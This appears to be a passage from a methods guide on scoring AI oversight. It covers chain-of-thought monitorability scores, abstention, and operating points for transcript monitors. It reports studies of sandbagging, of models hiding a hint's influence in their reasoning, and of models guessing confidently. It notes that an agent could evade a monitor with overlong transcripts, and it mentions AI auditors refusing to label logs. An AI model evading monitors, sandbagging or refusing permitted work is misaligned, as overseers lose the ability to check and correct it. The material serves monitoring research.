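Intervention tests need a more complicated version of the score. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question in 30% of runs without a hint and 60% of runs with a hint in favor of B. The hint clearly has an effect, but nobody can tell which of the B answers it caused, because the model would have given some of them anyway. There is therefore no list of truly positive cases to check the monitor against.

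Guan and colleagues get around this by estimating how many such cases there must be:

1. Run the model many times without the hint and many times with it, and call the shares of B answers p0 and p1. Here p0 = 0.30 and p1 = 0.60.
2. Subtract to get the total effect, p1 − p0 = 0.30.
3. Divide by p1 to get the attributable share, R = (p1 − p0) / p1 = 0.5. At least this share of the B answers given with the hint would not have occurred without it.
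4. Find the share of those B answers that the monitor flags, and score the hit rate as min(1, flag rate / R).
5. Multiply by specificity. This is the geometric mean of two rates: how often the monitor leaves alone hinted runs that didn't end in B, and how often it leaves alone runs without the hint.

In this example the hint may have caused only half of the B answers, so a monitor that flags half of them gets a perfect hit rate, even if it flags the wrong half.

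This leniency raises the score that guessing can achieve. A guesser that flags a share q of all runs has a specificity of 1 − q and a hit rate of q/R until q reaches R, and 1 after that. Flagging more than R only lowers specificity, so the best guesser flags at most R. In that range the score is q(1 − q)/R, which increases until q is 0.5. The best guesser therefore flags a share R and scores 1 − R if R is at most 0.5, and otherwise flags half of all runs and scores 0.25/R.

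| p0 | p1 | Attributable share R | Best share to flag | Guessing floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.97 |

A g-mean² of 0.75 is a good result if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, but it is no better than guessing if the hint raises that answer's frequency from 30% to 40%.

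In the last row, the most extreme case, the model gives 31 B answers in 100 hinted runs, and the hint may have caused as few as one of them. A monitor therefore gets a perfect hit rate by flagging any one of the 31. The floor of 0.97 assumes a very large number of runs. With 100 runs in each condition, a guesser that flagged 3% of them would often miss all 31 B answers. It would do better to flag about 10%, for an average score of 0.87.

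These floors are too low if the guesser can see whether the prompt contains the hint. It can then flag none of the runs without the hint, which makes that half of the specificity perfect. The best score from guessing rises to √(1 − R) for any R up to two thirds, which is 0.71 in the example with R = 0.5.

### Effects that are only noise

A hint's small effect is also hard to distinguish from no effect. OpenAI's tests run each item 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. In the 2025 paper, Guan and colleagues kept only the items on which the target answer was more common with the intervention. They point out in their April 2026 correction that about half of all items would pass this filter even if the intervention had no effect.

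Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 9 of 30 runs without the hint and 12 of 30 with it. If the true rate is 30% in both conditions, chance will produce an increase of at least three about a quarter of the time. R is 0.25 in this example even though the hint had no effect. A perfect monitor would flag none of the 12 answers and score 0, while a monitor that flagged a quarter of all runs at random would average about 0.6.

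One remedy is to keep only items with a clearly significant effect, defined as one more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. This favors items on which luck exaggerated the effect, and calculating R from the same runs would carry that exaggeration into the score. Guan and colleagues therefore split each item's runs at random, using 60% to decide whether the item qualifies and the other 40% to calculate the score, so that luck in the selection runs can't inflate the effect measured in the others. The effect must also be positive in the 40%.

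The correction overturned one of the original findings. In the sandbagging test, the prompt encourages a model to give wrong answers on purpose, and the monitor looks for signs of this in the reasoning. Late in one training run, g-mean² fell because the monitor was losing points for failing to detect sandbagging that mostly wasn't happening. The drop had looked as if the model were learning to hide its sandbagging, but the average effect of the prompt had also fallen toward zero. When Guan and colleagues read samples, they found that many of the wrong answers weren't the ones the prompt had suggested. With the new filter, fewer than 10% of items qualified from about step 600 onward, and OpenAI treats results below 10% as too unreliable to report.

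The new filter uses 18 runs per condition to test each item, so even a hint that raises an answer's frequency from 30% to 60% will pass only about half the time. That leaves 12 runs per condition for estimating R, which is very few. Items that pass can still have a guessing floor above 0.25. At a base rate of 30%, an item needs a measured effect of about 30 points to qualify, which corresponds to an R and a floor of about 0.5 each.

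The August 2026 critique shows how few items can qualify. The critics ran hint tests on three open models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, then resampled the runs 100 times to see how often each item would qualify. The ranges cover the three models.

| Benchmark | Items | Average share that qualified | Items that qualified every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition math) | 90 | 19% to 24% | 7 to 15 |
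| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 445 | 16% to 17% | 24 to 31 |
| MATH (competition math) | 500 | 3% to 5% | 2 to 6 |

MATH would fall below OpenAI's 10% threshold for all three models. On the other two benchmarks, the score depends on a small set of questions that differs from model to model. Two models' GPQA scores are therefore based on partly different questions. Stronger hints would let more questions qualify, but the critics point out that a hint may be strong for one model and weak for another. Comparing two models only on questions that qualify for both would be fairer, though it would leave even fewer questions.

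### Bounds on what the monitor detected

More runs would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't reveal which answers the hint caused. Fu and colleagues define causal recall as the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor flags, and prove that the adjusted hit rate is only an upper bound on it. They also derive a lower bound:

max(0, (flag rate + R − 1) / R)

In the example with R = 0.5, suppose there are 60 B answers given with the hint, at least 30 of which needed it, and the monitor flags 54. At best, the flagged answers include all 30 that needed the hint. At worst, they include all 30 of the others and only 24 that needed it. Causal recall is therefore between 80% and 100%, which is good evidence that the monitor works.

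Now suppose a guesser flags 30 of the 60 answers. These could be the 30 caused answers or the 30 others, so causal recall could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The adjusted hit rate is 100%, the top of that range. The guesser flags both kinds equally often, so its actual causal recall is about 50%.

Multiplying the lower bound by specificity gives a much stricter score. A monitor that only guesses can score at most R/4, which is 0.125 when R is 0.5 and close to zero when R is small. A monitor that scores well has therefore certainly detected something, but good monitors can also score low when effects are weak. The two bounds are equal only if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint. Test designers could narrow the gap by choosing hinted answers that the model would rarely give without the hint.

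Further assumptions could also narrow the range. Suppose the hint never turns the model away from B, and the monitor flags unaffected B answers at the same rate f as it flags runs without the hint. Causal recall is then (flag rate − (1 − R) × f) / R. For a guesser that flags a share q of everything, this equals q, so informedness is again zero, as it should be. The assumption about f is the weak point, because a model may discuss a hint at length and then give the answer it would have given anyway.

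Fu and colleagues used both bounds to test whether training can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. They trained three open models with three methods meant to make the models explain how a hint or similar prompt change affected their decisions, and scored the results with three monitors. The score based on the upper bound rose in all 27 combinations, and the score based on the lower bound rose in 26. Mistral Small 3.2 gained the most, rising from 46 to 76 out of 100 on the upper-bound score and from 37 to 62 on the lower-bound score.

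The upper and lower versions sometimes disagree on individual tasks. After one training method, Qwen3.5-4B's score on logic questions with a suggested answer rose 12.5 points on the upper version and fell 6.2 on the lower. A researcher who reported only the usual g-mean² would have called this a clear success, but it could equally be a decline. Chance may also have influenced the scores, because Fu and colleagues ran each item only eight times per condition and required only that p1 exceed p0.

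They mention that OpenAI researchers published equivalent bounds on October 20, 2026, in a note titled *Beyond g-mean²*. So the score's creators and an outside team agree that the adjusted hit rate is a best case.

### Comparing models and settings

A hit rate alone is easier to understand than g-mean², and OpenAI has also used it to measure monitorability. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document that accompanies the model, reports that Astra is less monitorable than earlier models. According to an excerpt in *astra is hard to monitor*, the measure for reasoning was the hit rate, or recall, of a monitor that saw only the inputs and the chain of thought. But any monitor can raise its hit rate by flagging more, so hit rates are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. G-mean² at least penalizes the extra false alarms.

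The product of hit rate and specificity, or g-mean², is most useful for comparing versions of one model on the same test. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to reason more briefly, then checked whether a monitor could still detect when a user's views or a misleading medical cue had influenced an answer. On the test with users' views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below the original model, although some wrote 70% less. On medical questions, the heaviest compression lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 0.87 to 0.62.

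A guesser could also score 0.62 if the cue accounted for only 38% of the cued answers, so readers can't tell from the score how much monitorability is left unless R is reported with it. A change in R after training could also move the score by itself. But here the reasoning also changed in a way that would make monitoring harder. After training, Qwen3-4B presented the cue as mere confirmation of its own conclusion in 37% of cued answers, up from 11%. The decline is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

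Comparisons between different kinds of test are much less reliable. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) added irrelevant details to prompts without telling the model to act on them or hide them. For example, a prompt might mention an airline's labor practices in passing before the model chose a flight. They told the GPT-5-based monitor which detail to look for.

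| Task | Share of influenced answers detected | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices between two options | 16% | 0.16 |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 57% | 0.49 |
| Hard questions after examples with the answer always in one position | 5% for six models, 75% for the seventh | 0.18 |
| Choosing a software library | 93% | 0.81 |

OpenAI's own suite gave average scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, and only the last task reaches that level. Like informedness, g-mean² can vary with the kind of bad cases, and also with the wording of the prompt. When Duzan and Cooper Stickland added an instruction to focus on practical factors, which a developer might use to reduce bias, detection on the everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%, while the models switched their answers almost as often as before.

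Two of the four scores are below the 0.25 that a coin flip can always get, but the monitor was not necessarily worse than a coin. A monitor that flags few answers but is nearly always right when it does would also score this low. The 16% detection rate is close to the score of 0.16, which suggests that false alarms were rare. This monitor would probably score above the coin on informedness, even though it scores below it on g-mean².

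## Abstention and coverage

The measures so far assume that the overseer gives a verdict on every case. The hypothetical consultancy team that reported 80% may have left out sessions in which the judge declined to decide. If the judge declined in 20 of 100 sessions and was right in 64 of the other 80, the team could correctly report accuracy as 80% of decided sessions or 64% of all sessions.

### Cases without a verdict

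A verdict can be missing for several reasons, and they call for different treatment.

- An overseer that declines to answer, or abstains, has considered the case but is too uncertain to decide.
- An overseer that declares a tie has reached a judgment, namely that the two sides are equally good. A group of raters can also tie by splitting evenly.
- An overseer that defers passes the case to someone else, usually a person, whose verdict then counts.
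- A refusal or an unreadable reply contains no judgment at all. The model may object to the task, run out of room for the transcript, or answer in a format that the scoring program can't read.

"Not enough evidence" can be a verdict, and it can be right or wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) distinguishes this verdict from abstention. The paper's system for checking scientific claims can return it, but can also withhold it, like any other verdict, if the system's confidence is low.

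AI judges sometimes take a side when they should report that the evidence conflicts. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four AI judges 150 claims that a fact-checking benchmark labels as having conflicting evidence. "Conflicting" was one of the available verdicts, but the judges sided for or against the claim in 21% to 48% of cases. When asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the judges answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had taken a side, so a judge can evidently detect conflicting evidence without returning a "conflicting" verdict. The exact rates depend on the benchmark's labels, which nobody has independently checked.

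Researchers also disagree about how to score refusals and unreadable replies. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts them as wrong, so that a model can't raise its score by skipping hard questions. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) leaves them out of precision, recall and F1 but keeps them in the denominator of accuracy, so a model's accuracy and F1 can be calculated on different sets of cases. The choice can matter more for some models than others. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which had AI models sort documents into categories, Mistral 7B gave 2,771 unreadable replies on 38,377 documents and gpt-oss-20b gave 9. Dropping the unreadable replies raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points.

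*JudgeSense* (2026) measures whether AI judges keep the same verdict when someone rewords their instructions. It counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement but excludes refusals, because a judge that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly consistent. It compares judges on the items that all of them answered, and adds a worst-case figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement. If both rank the judges in the same order, the ranking doesn't depend on how refusals are treated.

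### Coverage and the fate of declined cases

Coverage is the share of cases on which the overseer gives a verdict. Selective accuracy, or accuracy on answered cases, is the share of those verdicts that are right. Risk is one minus selective accuracy.

Suppose a full-coverage protocol answers every case and is right 80% of the time, while a selective protocol answers half of the cases and is right on 90% of those. The selective protocol is more accurate on the cases it answers, but someone still has to deal with the cases it declined.

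| What happens to the declined half | Selective protocol, all cases | Full-coverage protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 45% | 80% |
| Settled by coin flip | 70% | 80% |
| Sent to an expert who is right 70% of the time | 80% | 80% |
| Sent to a perfect expert | 95% | 80% |

If a protocol answers half the cases with 90% accuracy and a coin flip decides the rest, its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. Whether it ranks above a protocol that answers every case with 80% accuracy depends on whether the declined cases go to someone who is right more or less than 70% of the time. A report on a selective protocol therefore has to include its coverage and what happens to the declined cases.

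Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested such a handover at Google DeepMind. An AI fact-checker rated 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority. For the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or lower, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority vote of crowd workers. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all sentences, the crowd workers alone on 80.6%, and the combination on 89.3%.

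Crowd workers also struggled with the sentences the AI was unsure about, getting 71.3% of them right, compared with 60.5% for the AI. These figures imply that the AI was right on about 92.4% of the sentences it kept. Deciding the other 280 by coin flip would have given an overall accuracy of 86.2%, which is worse than using the AI for everything. Assuming a perfect expert decided them would have given 93.5%, making the gain over the AI alone look more than three times as large as it was with crowd workers.

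Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among those that worked best on these same sentences, which probably inflates the result a little. A later round of ratings, from crowd workers who had become more practiced, gave 90.3% at the same threshold. The paper's scoring also treats two kinds of missing verdict differently. It counts "can't confidently assess" as wrong but a tied vote as "inaccurate", so the crowd gets credit for a tie whenever the sentence was inaccurate.

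### The risk–coverage curve

An overseer that states its confidence can operate at many levels of coverage, because the experimenter can choose how much confidence to require. The risk–coverage curve shows the risk at each level of coverage. Suppose the full-coverage protocol gives 200 verdicts at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Coverage down to this level | Risk at that coverage |
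|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 95 | 50% | 5% |
| Medium | 60 | 45 | 80% | 12.5% |
| Low | 40 | 20 | 100% | 20% |

If this protocol also answered only half of the cases, it would be right on 95% of them, compared with 90% for the selective protocol. If a perfect expert handled the other half, its overall accuracy would be 97.5%, compared with 95% for the selective protocol. The selective protocol scored higher in the earlier comparison only because it alone could pass cases to the expert.

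The area under the risk–coverage curve is the average risk across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For the protocol in the table it is 0.086. This measure has a guessing floor too. An overseer that declined cases at random would have the same risk at every coverage, so its area would equal its overall error rate e, which is 0.20 here. If every wrong verdict had lower confidence than every right one, the area would be

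e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e)

which is 0.021 when e is 0.20. The protocol's confidence therefore achieves (0.20 − 0.086) / (0.20 − 0.021) = 0.64 of the possible improvement over declining at random. Without this correction, an overseer can have a smaller area simply because it makes fewer mistakes, even if its confidence is useless. The area also gives as much weight to 5% coverage as to 95%, although few overseers could be useful while answering one case in twenty.

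*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues for comparing methods at matched coverage. In its example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% of all questions, compared with 8%), but the second gives more right ones (72%, compared with 4.95%). Neither comparison shows which model is better at declining the questions it would get wrong, since the second might also get 99% right on the 5% of questions where its confidence is highest.

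Any single score over all questions assigns a value to declining to answer. Accuracy counts a declined question as a wrong answer, the share of wrong answers counts it as a right one, and accuracy minus the share of wrong answers counts it as halfway between right and wrong. A model can therefore improve its score by declining more or less often, without getting better at choosing which questions to decline.

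At a fixed coverage c, risk depends on how often the overseer would be wrong if it answered everything, e, and on w, the share of declined cases that it would have got wrong:

risk = (e − (1 − c) × w) / c

In the table, 35 of the 100 medium- and low-confidence verdicts are wrong, so at 50% coverage the risk is (0.20 − 0.5 × 0.35) / 0.5 = 5%. If an overseer declines at random, w equals e and the risk stays at e.

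Zhang and colleagues used a version of this equation to study TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives nothing for abstaining. They compared it, at the same coverage, with the original model plus a separate confidence threshold. With a simple confidence measure, based on the probability the model gave its own answer, 59% of the declined answers would have been wrong. A better measure, based on whether repeated answers had the same meaning, raised this to 85%, about the same as TruthRL's 84%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues then trained a model only for accuracy and added a threshold afterward. Its risk averaged 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, but it won only 17 of 27 comparisons, so the two perform similarly. The thresholded model's clearer advantage is that users can still adjust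 its coverage.

Without matched coverage, a lower error rate may only mean that a system answered fewer cases. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested AI evaluators on 216 synthetic job interview answers. One evaluator decided 154 cases (71.3%) and disagreed with the reference verdict in 3 of them (1.95%). Another decided 200 cases (92.6%) and disagreed in 9 (4.50%). Alsayed also tested a safeguard that withheld a decision if rewording the answer changed the outcome. It withheld 11 more decisions, 10 of which had agreed with the reference.

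### Penalties for wrong answers

A test can also discourage guessing through its scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and declining earns nothing. An overseer that is right with probability q can expect to earn

q − (1 − q) × L

by answering. A random guesser with k options has q = 1/k, and its expected score is zero if L = 1/(k − 1). The penalty is then 1 point with two options and a third of a point with four. If the overseer answers everything, its average score under this rule equals its accuracy corrected for guessing.

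This penalty only removes the reward for pure guessing. An overseer that is 30% sure of an answer on a four-option test should still give it. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty has to be

L = t / (1 − t)

because the expected score is then (q − t) / (1 − t), which is positive only if q is greater than t. Setting t to 1/k gives the penalty for random guessing again. This is an application of Chow's rule, which Xu traces to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. It says to decline whenever no answer is probable enough to reach a threshold, and the costs of errors and of declining determine the threshold.

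The table applies these penalties to the full-coverage and selective protocols, with each protocol's behavior unchanged.

| Penalty L | Answering pays above | Full-coverage protocol | Selective protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.00 | 0.00 |

The ranking reverses at t = 70%, the same figure as for the expert. The figures match because a penalty of t/(1 − t) ranks protocols in the same order as no penalty and t points for each declined case. A declined case would earn t points on average if it went to someone who is right with probability t. Experimenters who know who will handle the declined cases, and how accurately, can therefore calculate the penalty, provided that all wrong verdicts are equally bad and handing over a case has no drawbacks of its own.

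Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this reasoning to explain why AI models state falsehoods with confidence. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating t and the penalty in each question. (They give the penalty for t = 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

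*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), their follow-up in *Nature*, tests this proposal on 4,326 factual questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the instructions stated the scoring, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The researchers also had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers were inconsistent. When the instructions didn't state the scoring, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.28.

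Models can learn to respond to a stated threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) explain why an earlier attempt to train this behavior failed. The training algorithm rescaled the rewards, which usually removed the differences between penalties. When they removed that step and limited the largest penalties, a small model declined about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and 49% at a target of 90%. Accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target.

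An overseer that states a probability doesn't need a separate test for each threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging a rescaled version of the penalty rule over all thresholds gives a reward for correctness minus the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

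### Whether models decline the right cases

Adding an abstention option to a prompt can lead a model to decline questions it would otherwise answer correctly. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) gave three AI models 1,000 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Adding "Unknown" as an option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Adding a random word such as "Cerulean" instead had much the same effect. Without the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had declined. The option made little difference on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

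Ling and colleagues conclude that abstention can be an artifact of the prompt. Their figures show that it was also partly informative. The published averages imply that the models were right on about 91% of the problems they still answered, compared with 79% of all problems before abstention. About 34% of the declined answers would have been wrong, compared with 21% overall. The models were therefore better than chance at choosing what to decline, but they declined too often for a test with a penalty of 1, where an answer with a 66% chance of being right is worth giving. The problems come from collections in which "Unknown" is sometimes the correct answer, which may have made the models more likely to choose it.

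*AbstentionBench* (2025) measures the opposite failure, answering when no answer is justified, by the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. It finds that more accurate models aren't necessarily better at declining them. A model that declined everything would get a perfect score, so the measure needs a companion figure for answerable questions. *AbstentionBench* omits this figure because it found few unjustified abstentions, but the logic problems show that we can't assume they are rare.

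A judge's confident verdicts can also be less reliable than they first appear. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had an AI judge predict from screenshots which of two web page designs had won a real trial with customers. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with the outcomes, measured by kappa, was 0.141 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25) over 330 trials. Kappa rose to 0.294 (0.11 to 0.47) when the judge decided only the 49% of trials on which its repeated votes agreed most clearly. But the two intervals overlap considerably, and the agreement threshold was one of three tried. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases, which can change when a judge declines some of them.

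In a test on 109 new trials, the judge followed a stricter rule and decided only when its votes were unanimous. It decided 33 trials, with a kappa of −0.10. It was right on 75.8% of them, but always choosing the newer design would have been right on 93.9%. With so few trials, this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it doesn't confirm it either. The judge's verdicts matched those of an earlier run on all 31 trials that both runs decided unanimously, so its consistency was no evidence of accuracy. The company behind the study, Squoosh, sells related software, though it reported the unfavorable test in full.

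A threshold is more trustworthy if researchers set it using a separate group of cases and allow for sampling error. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) did this for AI judges comparing text summaries, with a target of at least 90% agreement with people. Relying on GPT-4's stated probabilities gave 89.6% coverage but met the target in only 42% of repeated trials. The paper's method, which passes uncertain cases from cheaper judges to stronger ones, met it in 90.8% of trials at 55.7% coverage. The models are now old, but the statistical guarantee holds for any model as long as new cases come from the same source as those used to set the threshold.

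### Debate judges and monitors

The definitions and scoring rules apply to oversight without change. Debate judges who state probabilities, as in the study by Michael and colleagues, already provide the data for a risk–coverage curve. The measured rates are much less likely to carry over, because almost all of them come from tasks in which nobody was trying to mislead the overseer. A dishonest debater tries to make the judge confident in the wrong answer, which would put errors among the high-confidence verdicts that a threshold keeps. Training debaters to be more persuasive would also change the cases, so a guarantee established beforehand would no longer hold.

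Jain and colleagues come closest to testing debate on declined cases. They showed some crowd workers two AI-written arguments, one for each verdict, on sentences the AI was unsure about. These workers did no better than those without help. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised average accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, though this benefit disappeared once workers had more practice. The debate had one round, without rebuttals, so longer debates might do better.

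If the agent's answer stands when the judge declines to decide, a dishonest debater can also win by confusing the judge. Experimenters could measure this by reporting coverage separately for cases with an honest agent and cases with a dishonest one.

Missing verdicts affect a monitor's hit rate and false-alarm rate differently. Suppose a monitor reads 100 bad and 900 good transcripts and returns no usable verdict on 20 of each, perhaps because it refuses, as some AI auditors have refused to label logs. It flags 64 of the remaining 80 bad transcripts and 44 of the remaining 880 good ones.

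| Treatment of missing verdicts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 80% | 5.0% | 0.75 |
| Counted as passes | 64% | 4.9% | 0.59 |
| Counted as flags | 84% | 7.1% | 0.77 |

Counting missing verdicts as flags gives the highest informedness because missing verdicts are nine times as common among bad transcripts as among good ones. A real monitor should be scored using the row that matches what happens to the transcripts it doesn't read. If they go through unchecked, the hit rate is 64%, and an agent could lower that rate further by producing transcripts too long for the monitor to read.

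## Costs of errors and the choice of operating point

The hypothetical monitoring team hasn't said how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A false alarm might waste ten minutes of a reviewer's time, while a miss might let sabotaged code into a product. The relative harm of the two errors determines how suspicious a transcript should look before the monitor flags it, and sometimes which of two monitors is better.

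### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Most monitors give each transcript a suspicion score, and someone chooses a threshold above which the monitor flags the transcript. Lowering the threshold catches more bad transcripts but also flags more good ones. Each threshold has its own hit rate and false-alarm rate, and this pair is the monitor's operating point.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It runs from 0% on both, where the monitor flags nothing, to 100% on both, where it flags everything. A guesser's curve is the straight line between these two points, because a guesser flags good and bad transcripts at the same rate.

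The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random bad transcript scores higher than a random good one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor, and it doesn't depend on prevalence. But very different monitors can have the same AUROC. For example, a monitor that identifies 60% of bad transcripts with certainty and can't distinguish the rest from good ones has an AUROC of 0.80. So does a monitor that identifies 60% of good transcripts with certainty and can't distinguish the rest from bad ones.

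| False-alarm rate | Hit rate if the monitor recognizes 60% of bad transcripts | Hit rate if it recognizes 60% of good transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 62% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 68% | 50% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

The monitor in the last column would be almost useless to a team that can tolerate only 1% false alarms, but a team that must catch everything and can read 40% of good transcripts would prefer it. The area under the curve does not show this difference because it gives equal weight to all false-alarm rates, including many at which nobody would run a monitor.

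### Hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate

A common alternative is to set a limit on the false alarm rate and report the highest hit rate that a monitor reaches within it. A guesser's hit rate equals the limit, since flagging 5% of transcripts at random catches 5% of the bad ones. A related measure is the partial area under the ROC curve, which includes only false alarm rates up to the limit. Dividing this area by the limit gives the average hit rate over that range. With a limit of 5%, this average is 0.61 for the monitor that recognizes bad transcripts, 0.06 for the one that recognizes good transcripts, and 0.025 for a guesser.

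The choice of measure can change which method looks better. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) trained classifiers on a small number of labeled examples, chosen either at random or because the classifier was unsure about them. On a dataset for telling gamma rays from background events in telescope data, choosing uncertain examples instead of random ones raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 percentage points but lowered the hit rate by 3.2 points at a 1% false alarm rate and by 8.3 points at 5%. The dataset's documentation describes false alarms as the more serious error, so the method with higher balanced accuracy was worse for the telescope's purpose.

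Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, objects to comparisons at a fixed rate partly because researchers usually pick the threshold on the same data they use to report the result, which nobody can do in real use. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) rejects such measures for the same reason when the system's output is a decision. With 1,000 good transcripts, a threshold that gives 5% false alarms in the test could easily give from 3.6% to 6.4% on new transcripts from the same source. If the limit is 0.1%, the threshold depends on the one or two most suspicious good transcripts. As with thresholds for abstention, the remedy is to set the threshold on separate transcripts.

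Ferrer also points out that a fixed false-alarm rate implies different costs for different systems, because the threshold that gives 5% false alarms is optimal for a different ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost in each monitor. A better monitor might also do more good at a different rate. If an application requires a minimum performance, Ferrer suggests finding the cost ratio at which a baseline system would meet it, then judging every system by that ratio.

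A fixed limit on false alarms still makes sense when reviewers' time is the real constraint. If bad transcripts are rare, almost all flags are false alarms, so limiting false alarms is nearly the same as limiting how many transcripts people have to read.

### Expected cost

Expected cost combines both error rates with prevalence and the cost of each error. With h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the average cost per transcript is

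expected cost = π × (1 − h) × C_miss + (1 − π) × f × C_alarm

C_miss is the extra cost of missing a bad transcript instead of catching it, and C_alarm is the cost of flagging a good one. The result is hard to interpret without a baseline. The natural choice is the better of two policies that ignore the evidence, flagging nothing and flagging everything:

normalized cost = expected cost / min(π × C_miss, (1 − π) × C_alarm)

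A perfect monitor has a normalized cost of 0. Above 1, the monitor does more harm than the better blanket policy.

In a hypothetical comparison of two monitors, a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Monitor A catches 95% of bad transcripts with a false alarm rate of 5%, and Monitor B catches 70% with a false alarm rate of 0.2%.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Informedness | 0.90 | 0.70 |
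| Normalized cost if 1 transcript in 100 is bad | 0.56 | 3.0 |
| Normalized cost if 1 transcript in 100,000 is bad | 5.0 | 0.50 |

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts are bad, and a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms. Measured in false alarms, flagging everything costs 99,000. A misses 50 bad transcripts and raises 4,950 false alarms, for a total of 54,950. B raises only 198 false alarms but misses 300 bad transcripts, so its total is about 300,000, three times the cost of flagging everything.

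If only one of the 100,000 transcripts is bad, flagging nothing costs 1,000. A will probably catch the bad transcript, but its 5,000 false alarms cost five times as much as having no monitor. B has a 30% chance of missing it, which adds an expected cost of 300, and raises about 200 false alarms, for an expected total of about 500.

A has the higher informedness in both cases. Informedness equals one minus the normalized cost only when π × C_miss and (1 − π) × C_alarm are equal. Judging these monitors by informedness therefore means treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm when 1 transcript in 100 is bad, and 99,999 times as bad when 1 in 100,000 is. Ferrer makes the same point about balanced accuracy, which weights each kind of error by the inverse of its class's frequency.

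The ratio of those two products is enough to calculate normalized cost for any monitor:

w = (π × C_miss) / ((1 − π) × C_alarm)

A monitor beats both blanket policies only if w is between f/h and (1 − f)/(1 − h). If a miss still counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, A is worth using if between 1 in 19,000 and 1 in 54 transcripts are bad, and B is worth using if between 1 in 350,000 and 1 in 300 are. Where the ranges overlap, A is better than B if more than about 1 in 5,200 transcripts are bad.

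A team may not be able to flag every transcript, however. If it can review only a share k of them and ignores the evidence, the best it can do is pick that share at random. Suppose 1 transcript in 100 is bad and the team can review 5.9% of them, which is the share A flags. Random review would then have 17 times the error cost of A and three times that of B. So B is a poor substitute for reviewing every transcript, but it is much better than random review for a team that can't review them all.

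### Speaker recognition and medicine

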